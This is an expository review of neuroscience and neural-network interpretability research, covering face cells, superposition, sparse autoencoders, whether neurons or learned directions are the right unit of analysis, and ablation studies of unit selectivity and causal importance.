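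Researchers disagree about how common these neurons are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (2022) reports only limited nonlinear mixing in either area. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) found that, when a task required comparing two numbers, some prefrontal neurons responded to only one factor (a number, its order or the decision), while others combined them. The population's activity was highly mixed at first, but by the time of the decision it had become a simpler signal for "same" or "different" that also worked for new pairs of numbers.

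### Face cells and images without faces

Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, tested whether the trigger for face cells is really a face, as it seems to be. They used XDream, the live search with a generator network, to evolve images for neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. On average, the images evolved for face cells excited those cells as strongly as photographs of faces did. One cell fired 64 spikes per second above its resting rate for its evolved images, compared with 26 for human faces and 18 for monkey faces.

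Bardon and colleagues then showed people 39 images evolved for face cells and 47 evolved for cells that preferred other objects. In separate experiments, people said whether each image contained a face, rated how face-like it was from 1 to 5, and clicked on the mouth, guessing if necessary. The last column of the table shows how scattered different people's clicks were, and 0 would mean everyone clicked in the same place.

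| Images | Said there was a face | Face-like rating | Scatter of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Evolved for face cells | 19% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Evolved for other cells | 11% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 | 2.6 |

People still recognised the redrawn faces, so the generator's style doesn't explain why the evolved images didn't look like faces. Images evolved for face cells did look slightly more like faces than those evolved for other cells. When people chose from five categories that included "face", they picked it for 44% of the images evolved for face cells and 27% of the others.

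Among ordinary pictures, face cells tended to fire more for those that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. An experimenter who used only natural images could reasonably have concluded that the cells detect faces. The evolved images did not fit this pattern, because they produced high firing rates even though people gave them low ratings. However, the study compared a monkey's neurons with human ratings, and Bardon and colleagues acknowledge that a monkey might see faces where people don't.

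Bardon's article for a general audience, *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces*, uses a hypothetical "tennis neuron" to illustrate a truly categorical cell. It would fire for a racket, a ball and a court, which look nothing alike and are connected only by the idea of tennis. Face cells don't appear to work like this, since images with the right visual features can excite them without showing a face.

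Other experiments suggest which features matter. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022) used photographs of macaques with eyes, mouths, heads and bodies swapped between individuals. The neurons responded mostly to particular features and hardly at all to how these were combined. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) used 100 pictures of objects in which people see a face, each matched with a picture of the same kind of object without one. The parts of the object affected the neurons' responses more than a face-like layout did.

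Local features can't be the whole explanation, though. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that face cells also responded to the part of a picture where a body implied a face should be, even when something else was there.

### Several features, or one without a name?

A cell that responds to faces, clocks and round fruit could be polysemantic, or it could respond to one visual property that all three share but that has no name. Vinken, Prince and colleagues, in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* (2023), found evidence for a single property. They recorded from neurons in and around the face-selective regions of macaques while showing the animals hundreds of objects. A neuron's pattern of responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. There would be no reason to expect this if faces and other objects were unrelated triggers of the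 same neuron. Colour and simple measures of shape didn't explain the relationship.

Researchers often describe such a property as an axis, like the one Chang and Tsao found for faces, but in a space that covers all kinds of object. They run each image through a network such as AlexNet to get a list of features f, and model the neuron's response as

r = c · f

where c is a list of weights that sets the direction of the axis. For a face cell, faces lie near the high end. Cao (2025) applies a feature-based account to single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus. On such an account, a neuron that fires for several apparently unrelated people may do so because their faces have similar features.

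However, a single axis doesn't describe a face cell's whole response. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed monkeys 1,392 objects and between 1,050 and 2,000 faces. They estimated each cell's axis separately for objects and faces, in successive 20-millisecond windows. From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, the two axes were similar, and both pointed towards faces. After that, the object axis stayed the same but the face axis changed. In 62% of the cells in one region, the face axis clearly reversed in the two main dimensions of the feature space.

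Shi and colleagues conclude that the cells first help to detect a face and then to tell one face from another. They could reconstruct a face's identity more accurately from the later activity, provided they used enough cells. A strong response alone didn't trigger the switch. Pictures of headless animal bodies excited the cells more than some faces did, but only the faces triggered it.

A face cell can therefore respond most strongly to different faces at different moments, and a search that counts all its spikes together will mix these preferences. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay says that researchers should abandon strict definitions of tuning as a fixed response to particular stimuli.

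For a network unit, gradually changing one trigger into the other can help distinguish the possibilities. In the max unit, the response falls from 1.0 for a pure cat to about 0.62 partway and then rises to 0.8 for a pure car, so it has two separate peaks. The adding unit has no dip, because its response peaks at a blend of the two. Its responses fit a unit with two triggers and a unit with a single feature, "cat plus 0.8 car", equally well. Which description to use then depends on whether later layers treat cats and cars alike or use other units to separate them.

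### Cammarata's rereading of the network evidence

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued that the earlier paper's evidence for superposition had been a mistake. Cammarata presented this as an informal working hypothesis about real networks, so it doesn't contradict the mathematics of the toy models.

The essay returns to the car unit that fed into dog units. Superposition requires some later unit to recover the car from the combined activity of those dog units. Cammarata now says that "nothing reads that combination", and attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and to the network building complex features from simpler ones. According to the essay, this was the only such circuit the team showed, and Cammarata knows of no convincing second example. If Cammarata is right, the best-known example of superposition in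 an image classifier lacks the step that would make it useful.

Inception V1 still had many confusing units, especially in its last layer, where the team had found almost none that were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to an architecture that overloaded the later layers and to weak interpretability tools that made them look even less coherent. As evidence, he retrained the network with the same number of units and the same training data, but with architectural improvements developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100% of the last-layer units in the retrained network are easy to interpret.

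If other people agree with his judgement of the units, this is strong evidence that a network of that size doesn't need to mix unrelated features. It is weaker evidence about the original network, because a different architecture could have removed superposition that was there.

Cammarata therefore also retrained the original design, whose later layers remained messy, and followed its hardest-to-interpret units through training. He found that they began responding to things related to their existing triggers, rather than to arbitrary new ones. The essay calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. Its clearest example is a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might consider its triggers unrelated. The essay makes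 similar claims about language models in general, based on different measurements.

If networks mix unrelated features because they run out of units, smaller networks should have more units that respond to unrelated things. If units instead expand to cover related features, smaller networks should have units with broader but still coherent meanings. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports broader, coherent units in the smaller ones. In a small network, one unit responds to many kinds of car, while in a larger one, separate units respond to particular kinds.

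The weak point is judging which triggers are related. A long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, and a researcher who expects a connection may see one too easily. In a fairer test, people who don't know the hypothesis would rate how closely a unit's triggers are related, and would also rate triggers taken from different units for comparison. Researchers could also check records from training, where each new trigger should resemble one the unit already had if the hypothesis is right.

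If Cammarata is right, a researcher who finds a unit that responds to both cats and cars should look for intermediate cases and study how the unit developed during training. If superposition is the cause, the researcher should look at which other units are active at the same time, since only the units' combined activity distinguishes cats from cars.

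## Single neurons or learned directions as the unit of analysis

Because a feature may be spread over several units, a researcher has to choose what to maximise before searching for a best input. The alternative to a single unit is a direction, a weighted combination of the units in a layer:

f(x) = v · h(x) = v₁h₁(x) + … + vₙhₙ(x)

The vector h(x) lists the activations of the layer's n units for an input x, and v lists the weight on each unit. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Gradient ascent and searches for natural examples work the same way for any v. Choosing v is the hard part, because a layer has n units but infinitely many directions.

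### Random directions that look meaningful

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single units with directions chosen at random. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the test images that most activated a given unit shared a visible property, such as a round stroke at the bottom. The top images for a random direction also shared a property, such as a loop at the lower left. The researchers found the same with photographs in AlexNet, and concluded that units are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

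They judged this by looking at rows of images and reported no score for either kind. Most of the published digit rows show mainly one or two different digits, and a viewer can find a shared stroke in almost any row of twos. Late layers also tend to produce similar activity for similar images, so for many directions the top images will resemble one another whether or not the network uses that direction.

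There is also a mathematical reason to expect units to be special. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call a layer's units a "privileged basis" when a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. For example, if the function replaces negative numbers with zero, two units with totals of 1 and −1 become 1 and 0. Measured along the diagonal directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the same totals are 0 and 1.41. Neither is negative, so the function would leave them unchanged. A network therefore can't exchange its units for rotated combinations without changing what it computes. This makes training more likely to line features up with units, but doesn't guarantee it.

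The argument applies to the neurons inside a transformer's MLP blocks, but not to the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token to which every block adds its result. Blocks read that list through weighted sums, so its individual entries don't have the same status as neurons. The same is true of the entries in an MLP block's output. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned directions used these outputs to represent the neurons.

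### How a sparse autoencoder chooses directions

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) stopped using neurons as the unit of analysis because so many responded to a mixture of inputs. One neuron in their small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspected superposition, so they looked for more directions than the model had neurons. The model had a single layer with 512 MLP neurons, and the dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 directions.

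An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. This one takes the list x of 512 activations and computes

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x′ = b + f₁d₁ + … + f₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆

The number fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction, a list of 512 numbers with length 1. The weights wᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ also come from training, which used 8 billion examples to minimise

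loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + … + f₄₀₉₆)

The first part is the squared error in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total activity, so that only a few features are active for any one input.

The penalty determines which directions the autoencoder learns. Suppose two neurons often have activations of 3 and 4 together. A dictionary with one direction per neuron reproduces this pattern with two features, whose activations of 3 and 4 total 7. A dictionary that includes the direction (0.6, 0.8) needs one feature, with an activation of 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has the lower penalty, so a pattern that occurs often enough tends to get its own direction.

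The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly too small. With the single direction, the loss is (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 5 − λ/2 rather than at 5.

Bricken and colleagues reported that the typical feature was interpretable, whereas the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their interpretability scale. Some features had specific effects on the model's output and matched no single neuron. The researchers took no position on whether the model is really built from such features or the features are just a convenient description.

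They had also tried to avoid the problem by training models in which very few neurons were active at once. The neurons still responded to unrelated things, because doing so can lower a model's loss. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and the text contains one of four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron turns on for only one feature, the model predicts the next word perfectly when that feature is present and otherwise guesses among three words. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives better predictions, even though superposition is impossible with only one neuron.

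*Sparse Transformer* (2026) had more success with a model trained to keep only its strongest activations. A language model described each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to tell 10 passages that activated the neuron from 10 others. The language model was right 86.6% of the time, a relative improvement of 43% over its result for an ordinary model with the same loss. This implies about 61% for the ordinary model, compared with 50% for guessing.

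### What a dictionary adds and leaves out

A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder to study a network is studying a second network's approximation of it. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replaced a language model's residual stream at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate relies on extrapolation and describes the autoencoders of 2024, but it shows that a small rise in loss can mean a large drop in ability.

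The directions also depend on settings the researcher chooses, such as dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons. In a larger dictionary, one feature can split into several narrower ones. Arora and colleagues also mention absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a "city" feature might not activate on "Paris" because a separate "Paris" feature does. A researcher who labeled the "city" feature from its top examples would then wrongly expect it to activate on "Paris".

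In some cases, the second network may mostly relearn the first network's neurons. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes another problem with learned directions, which is interference. When features share units, as in the cat, car and tree example, each feature's direction also picks up traces of the others. This complicates the usual view that the direction of a layer's activity shows what is present and its length shows how strongly. A researcher who only maximises v · h(x) leaves out the nonlinear step that removes these traces, so the resulting image can also contain the interfering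 features.

### Directions in brain recordings

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared units with directions in both networks and brains. They used K-means to sort images into a chosen number of groups with similar activations across units, and took each group's average activations as a direction. They scored each unit or direction by a computer measure of how similar its five most activating images looked.

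In an early layer of ResNet-50 with 256 units, the K-means directions scored higher on average than both the units and the directions from a sparse autoencoder. They also made it easier for a program to predict which of two images would produce the stronger response, even when the images came from the middle of the range. The number of groups made little difference. Adding two units together sometimes gave a more coherent set of top images than either unit alone, but most pairs gave a less coherent one.

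The brain recordings gave similar results. In the recordings by Vinken and colleagues from 449 sites in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, the groups corresponded to things like faces, keyboard keys and round objects. Directions also did better than single units for 159 neurons in a macaque face area and for voxels from human fMRI. In the fMRI data, directions matched better across people and scanning sessions than single voxels did.

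These results don't show that the network or the brain uses the directions. K-means groups images that produce similar activity across all the units, whereas a unit's top images only have to produce high activity in that unit. The grouped images are therefore more likely to look alike, however later stages use the activity. Klindt and colleagues found a gap between units and directions even in untrained networks, where the directions can't be learned features.

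In brain recordings, noise may also bias the comparison towards directions over single neurons. If 100 neurons have independent noise of the same size, averaging them reduces the noise tenfold. A direction that pools many neurons would therefore have more consistent top images and match better between sessions than a single neuron, even if both carried the same information. Showing each image more often would reduce single-neuron noise and make the comparison fairer.

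### Cammarata's estimate for language models

In the essay that reinterpreted the cat-and-car evidence, Cammarata also argues that most neurons in current language models have an identifiable job. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and he and his colleagues did not yet understand 2 to 4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

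Neurons have two poles in models such as Qwen and Llama because each one multiplies two weighted sums:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the input to the block, g and u are the neuron's weights, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first sum works as a gate. If the gate's sum is 2 and the other sum is 3, the activation is about 5.3. If the other sum is −3, the activation is about −5.3. If the gate's sum is −2 instead, the activation's magnitude is only about 0.7 in both cases. When the gate's sum is large and positive, the activation can therefore be large with either sign, and the two signs have opposite effects on the residual stream.

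Counting poles separately is reasonable for the same reason that Karantzas and colleagues described both the most exciting and the most suppressive features of V4 neurons. But it also makes the result look cleaner. If a neuron responds positively to recipes and negatively to court rulings, counting by pole gives two units that each respond to one kind of text, instead of one neuron that responds to two.

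### Descriptions that predict a neuron's activity

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic study from Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The study tested three ways neurons could fail as units of analysis. Individual neurons might rarely matter, they might respond to too many kinds of input to summarise, or it might be hard to describe them precisely enough to predict their activity.

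Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero each time the model ran raised the loss by 2.9%, which would take a loss of 2.00 to about 2.06. If a neuron's weak activations have so little effect, a description of its strong ones covers most of what it contributes. A best stimulus is then more informative than it would be for a neuron whose weak activations also mattered.

They then grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" by the earlier neurons that drove them and the later neurons that used them, rather than by whether the texts seemed related. Most neurons had a single mode or one with far more effect than the others. Exceptions included a neuron that mainly concerned Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes.

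Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model used each description to predict whether the neuron would activate in a passage, and was 95% accurate when the comparison passages were random text. Random text makes this test easy, because the description "American states" could separate passages about Colorado from most random text even if the neuron responded to no other state.

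In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones that a model predicted from the description. The predicted activations removed 73% of the increase in loss that the best possible replacement could remove. For example, if switching off the neuron raised the loss by 0.10, and the best possible replacement could remove 0.08 of that, the predicted activations would remove about 0.058.

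Using the descriptions, a model also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These texts are optimised inputs, although the model didn't make them by swapping tokens one at a time. They are better evidence for a description than the top natural examples, because the model used the description to predict an input nobody had tested. But a text can activate a neuron more strongly than anything in the collection just by repeating one trigger, so a very high activation doesn't rule out other triggers.

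### One neuron that adds "John"

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examine both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they explain that each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector, w. The activation changes only the size and sign of this contribution, so two unrelated inputs that produce the same activation have exactly the same effect through that neuron.

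One neuron in Llama 3.1 makes the word "John" more likely in response to two prompts, one about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). It does this through negative activations, which add −w. Someone who read only the prompts would probably call the neuron polysemantic. An earlier automated description, based on when the neuron activates, didn't mention John.

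Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens, or Jacobian lens, to translate a neuron's contribution into words. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here shows how a small change in a middle layer affects what the model does later. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, warn that very noisy slopes at some positions spoil the average, and describe an improved version that mostly discards these slopes.

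Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

This weakens the case against using neurons as the unit of analysis, because a neuron with an odd mixture of triggers can have a simple role. Triggers still aren't a reliable guide to that role, since the best stimulus for the John neuron might be a passage about passwords. The 1% figure also depends on the J-lens, which could miss a contribution that affects later computation without favouring a recognisable word.

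### How many neurons a prediction needs

The Goodfire sparsity result came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, 17 of them ordinary "dense" models without experts. They kept the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many of the strongest neurons each model needed per token.

| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
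|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

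Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had a clear function, nobody could read them all to trace the prediction of one token completely. But the test didn't measure what any neuron responds to, so it doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90% estimate. The test may be stricter for larger models because they start with a lower loss. A 2.9% rise allows an increase of about 0.10 from a loss of 3.5 but only 0.06 from a loss of 2. This difference could explain part of the growth in the table.

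The Goodfire model itself looks less sparse when the test includes the shared expert, an MLP block that processes every token. The original test left this block out. With it included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit.

The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends only numerals to one expert, the top tokens for every neuron in that expert will be numerals. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with K-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The router's sorting is real because the router is part of the model, but a researcher should credit the router and the neuron together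 for the selectivity. The group hasn't run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

### What counts as one job

The share of neurons that seem to have a single function also depends on which activations a researcher counts. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 10 on 100 tokens about the Titanic and 3 on 900 tokens about other voyages. If the researcher counts only activations above half the maximum, the neuron appears to respond only to the Titanic. But 90% of its top 1,000 tokens are about other voyages. The label "ships" would cover both groups, but it is broader than the strongest examples suggest.

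A tool can also make a neuron appear to have more functions than it does. One program classified parts of the Titanic neuron's activity as unrelated, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat". The program processed only earlier words, so it couldn't detect this connection. Cammarata therefore treats the 90% figure as a rough guide. In smaller samples he studied more closely, about 97% of strong activations didn't look like arbitrary mixtures.

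Other neurons are harder to summarise. *DUNE* (2026) describes three from the smallest Gemma 3 model. One responds to web-page styling and conversational prose, another to chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. Automated descriptions of these neurons scored 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93, with the third neuron scoring highest. A description can therefore predict a neuron's activity well without identifying one specific function.

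Three neurons are weak evidence of how common such mixtures are, and Cammarata studied a model more than 100 times larger. *DUNE* also judges the neurons by the texts that activate them, so some might have a single effect on the output, like the John neuron. Still, Cammarata's account predicts that small networks have broad, coherent neurons, and web styling and conversation don't obviously form a coherent category.

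All of these estimates depend on the choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the forum writer testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests testing gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that a neuron's apparent theme could change with the dataset. Writing new texts outside the 10-billion-token collection partly addresses this concern, but a description based on ordinary text might still fail on an unusual prompt.

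### Tests that could decide between them

The best unit of analysis may differ between parts of the same model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra features into the residual stream but not into their MLP neurons. She argues that packing features everywhere would cause too much interference, and that it is much more necessary in the residual stream. If she is right, researchers should analyze neurons inside MLP blocks and learned directions between them. This would also help explain why Haider and colleagues found several concepts in each "neuron", since the units they studied were entries in the vector passed between layers.

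To compare neurons with learned directions inside MLP blocks, researchers would need to test both, along with random directions, on the same model and texts. Each method would have to keep the loss within the same limit, and the people judging the descriptions shouldn't know which kind of unit each one describes. The published figures don't allow this comparison, because Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model in 2023 and Goodfire studied a far larger one with better tools. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of Cammarata's 90% claim.

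Researchers could also test superposition directly by examining which earlier neurons feed a later neuron, such as one that detects cars. If cars are in superposition, the car neuron should combine earlier neurons that mainly respond to unrelated things, with weights that cancel those unrelated responses. If Cammarata is right, it should rely mainly on neurons for wheels, roads and other related things. Silencing each group in turn would show which one the car neuron depends on. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) found small groups of neurons that were enough to preserve some predictions, but left many prompts unexplained. Those prompts would be a good place to look for features that single neurons don't capture.

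The average loss is a poor way to detect such rare features. If a feature matters for one token in 10,000 and removing it raises the loss on that token by 5, the average rises by only 0.0005. Deleting 92.2% of activations could destroy many rare features and still raise the loss by only 2.9%. Researchers would need to measure the damage separately on rare facts, unusual languages and the odd prompts that testingthewaters lists. If weak activations prove essential in those cases, learned directions would be more useful for studying rare behaviour, even if neurons are good enough for ordinary text.

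Some researchers now have less need to settle whether neurons or directions are the right unit. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose models completely into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could improve safety sooner, such as monitoring a model's unspoken reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. For those purposes, a neuron or direction can be useful even if it isn't one of the model's basic parts.

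## Selectivity and causal importance

A unit's triggers can be a poor guide to its effect on the output, as the neuron that adds "John" showed. A unit can be essential even if it responds to everything, or have no effect on the output even if it responds to only one kind of thing.

### Two small networks

Suppose a network should output 1 for pictures of dogs and 0 for all others. One design has two units, a and b, that both have an activation of 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else:

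y = min(1, a + b)

For a dog, a and b add up to 2, and the formula caps the output at 1. Setting a to zero lowers the sum to 1, so the output stays the same. Unit a is perfectly selective for dogs, but removing it has no effect because b alone is enough to reach the cap.

Another design multiplies a by a unit c, which has an activation of 1 for every picture:

y = a · c

Every picture activates c equally, so a search for c's best stimulus would find nothing of interest. But the network can't recognise dogs without c, because setting c to zero makes the output 0 for every picture, including dogs.

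Other interventions on these networks give different results:

| Network | Picture | Intervention | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | Dog | Set a to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(1, a + b) | Dog | Set a and b to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| min(1, a + b) | Cat | Set a to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a · c | Dog | Set c to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a · c | Dog | Set c to its average, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Switching *a* on during a picture of a cat changes the output, so stimulation reveals an influence that removing *a* did not reveal. The result for *c* depends on the value the experimenter replaces it with.

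### Removing units from image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether a unit's selectivity predicts how much removing it harms the network's performance. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. Their selectivity index took a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and its average for all the other classes, then divided the difference between the two by their sum, as in the face-cell recordings. By this measure, unit a in the examples above has a selectivity of 1 and unit c has 0.

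Morcos and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero and measured the rise in the network's loss on test images. In the digit network, selectivity hardly predicted this rise (correlation 0.095), and many highly selective units made very little difference. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues warned that searching for a unit's optimal input may therefore be misleading.

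However, they acknowledge that their index measures selectivity for classes, not for visual features. A unit sharply tuned to vertical edges has an index near 0, because photographs of every class contain vertical edges. Early layers have many units like this, and later layers depend on them.

The index also undervalues units that separate groups of classes. With ten equally common classes, a unit that responds equally to five of them has an index of only 0.38, but it provides 1 bit of information about the class. A unit that responds to a single class has an index of 1 and provides 0.47 bits. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the results were similar when the researchers measured information instead of selectivity.

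Average accuracy can hide what a unit does, just as average loss can hide rare features. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed single units from a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

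For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 percentage points. The largest loss across 365 classes will usually be above zero by chance, but a loss of 23 points means 46 more errors on 200 test photographs, which is too many to dismiss as noise.

The classes that lost the most accuracy when a unit was removed generally matched the photographs that most activated it. For example, removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. A unit's best stimuli can therefore help predict which classes its removal will affect, but they are less useful for predicting how large the effect will be. Barrett and colleagues found that the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its largest loss in any class had a magnitude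 of only about 0.22, because many highly selective units weren't important even for a single class. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights was a better predictor of its overall importance.

### Removing groups of units

Removing one unit at a time doesn't show the importance of units that can substitute for each other, like a and b. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues also found no benefit from selectivity when they removed single units, but a mild benefit when they removed several together.

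In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied groups of units in another scene classifier, VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has 512 units. They used training images to rank the units by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes, then tested them on new images.

| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | Choosing among all 365 classes |
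|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Chance accuracy was 50% in the ski resort test and 0.27% in the other. The 20 most important units were therefore nearly enough to recognise ski resorts, and without them the network did little better than chance. The same held across the other classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

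To label the units, the researchers compared the area where each was most active with computer-drawn outlines of 1,825 visual concepts. The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. This is good evidence for the labels, because the researchers had chosen the units by their effect on accuracy rather than by what they seemed to detect.

Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes matched a visual concept more closely than units important to one class or none. This helps reconcile their results with those of Morcos and colleagues. A snow unit could help the network recognise glaciers and igloos as well as ski resorts, so it may be important and have a clear best stimulus without being especially selective for any one class.

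They ran similar tests on an image generator, where units help to produce objects instead of detecting them. In a generator of church scenes, switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the generator filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units could replace a window with a door, but it didn't add doors to trees or the sky. A unit's effect therefore depends on what the rest of the network is doing. The earlier *GAN Dissection* (2018) separates the question of which units' activity matches the trees in an image from the question of which units cause the trees to appear.

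### Training networks to be less selective

Removing a unit from a finished network doesn't show whether the network needed a selective unit in the first place. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed the amount of selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up. The output layer, which has to be selective for classes, was left out.

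They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, 20 times for each setting. Without the extra term, average selectivity was 0.35 and test accuracy was 51.6%. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%, and at 0.12 accuracy was about the same as without the term. Accuracy fell increasingly far only when selectivity was below about 0.10. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at the strongest setting accuracy fell to about 25%.

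Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only moved class information from single units to combinations of units. They searched for the weighted combination with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty increased, so the networks had not kept the same selectivity in combinations of units.

These experiments show that a network can learn to classify images without very selective units, but not that the selective units in an ordinary network do nothing. A network trained with the penalty can find another solution during training, whereas the network with the bed unit had already come to rely on that unit.

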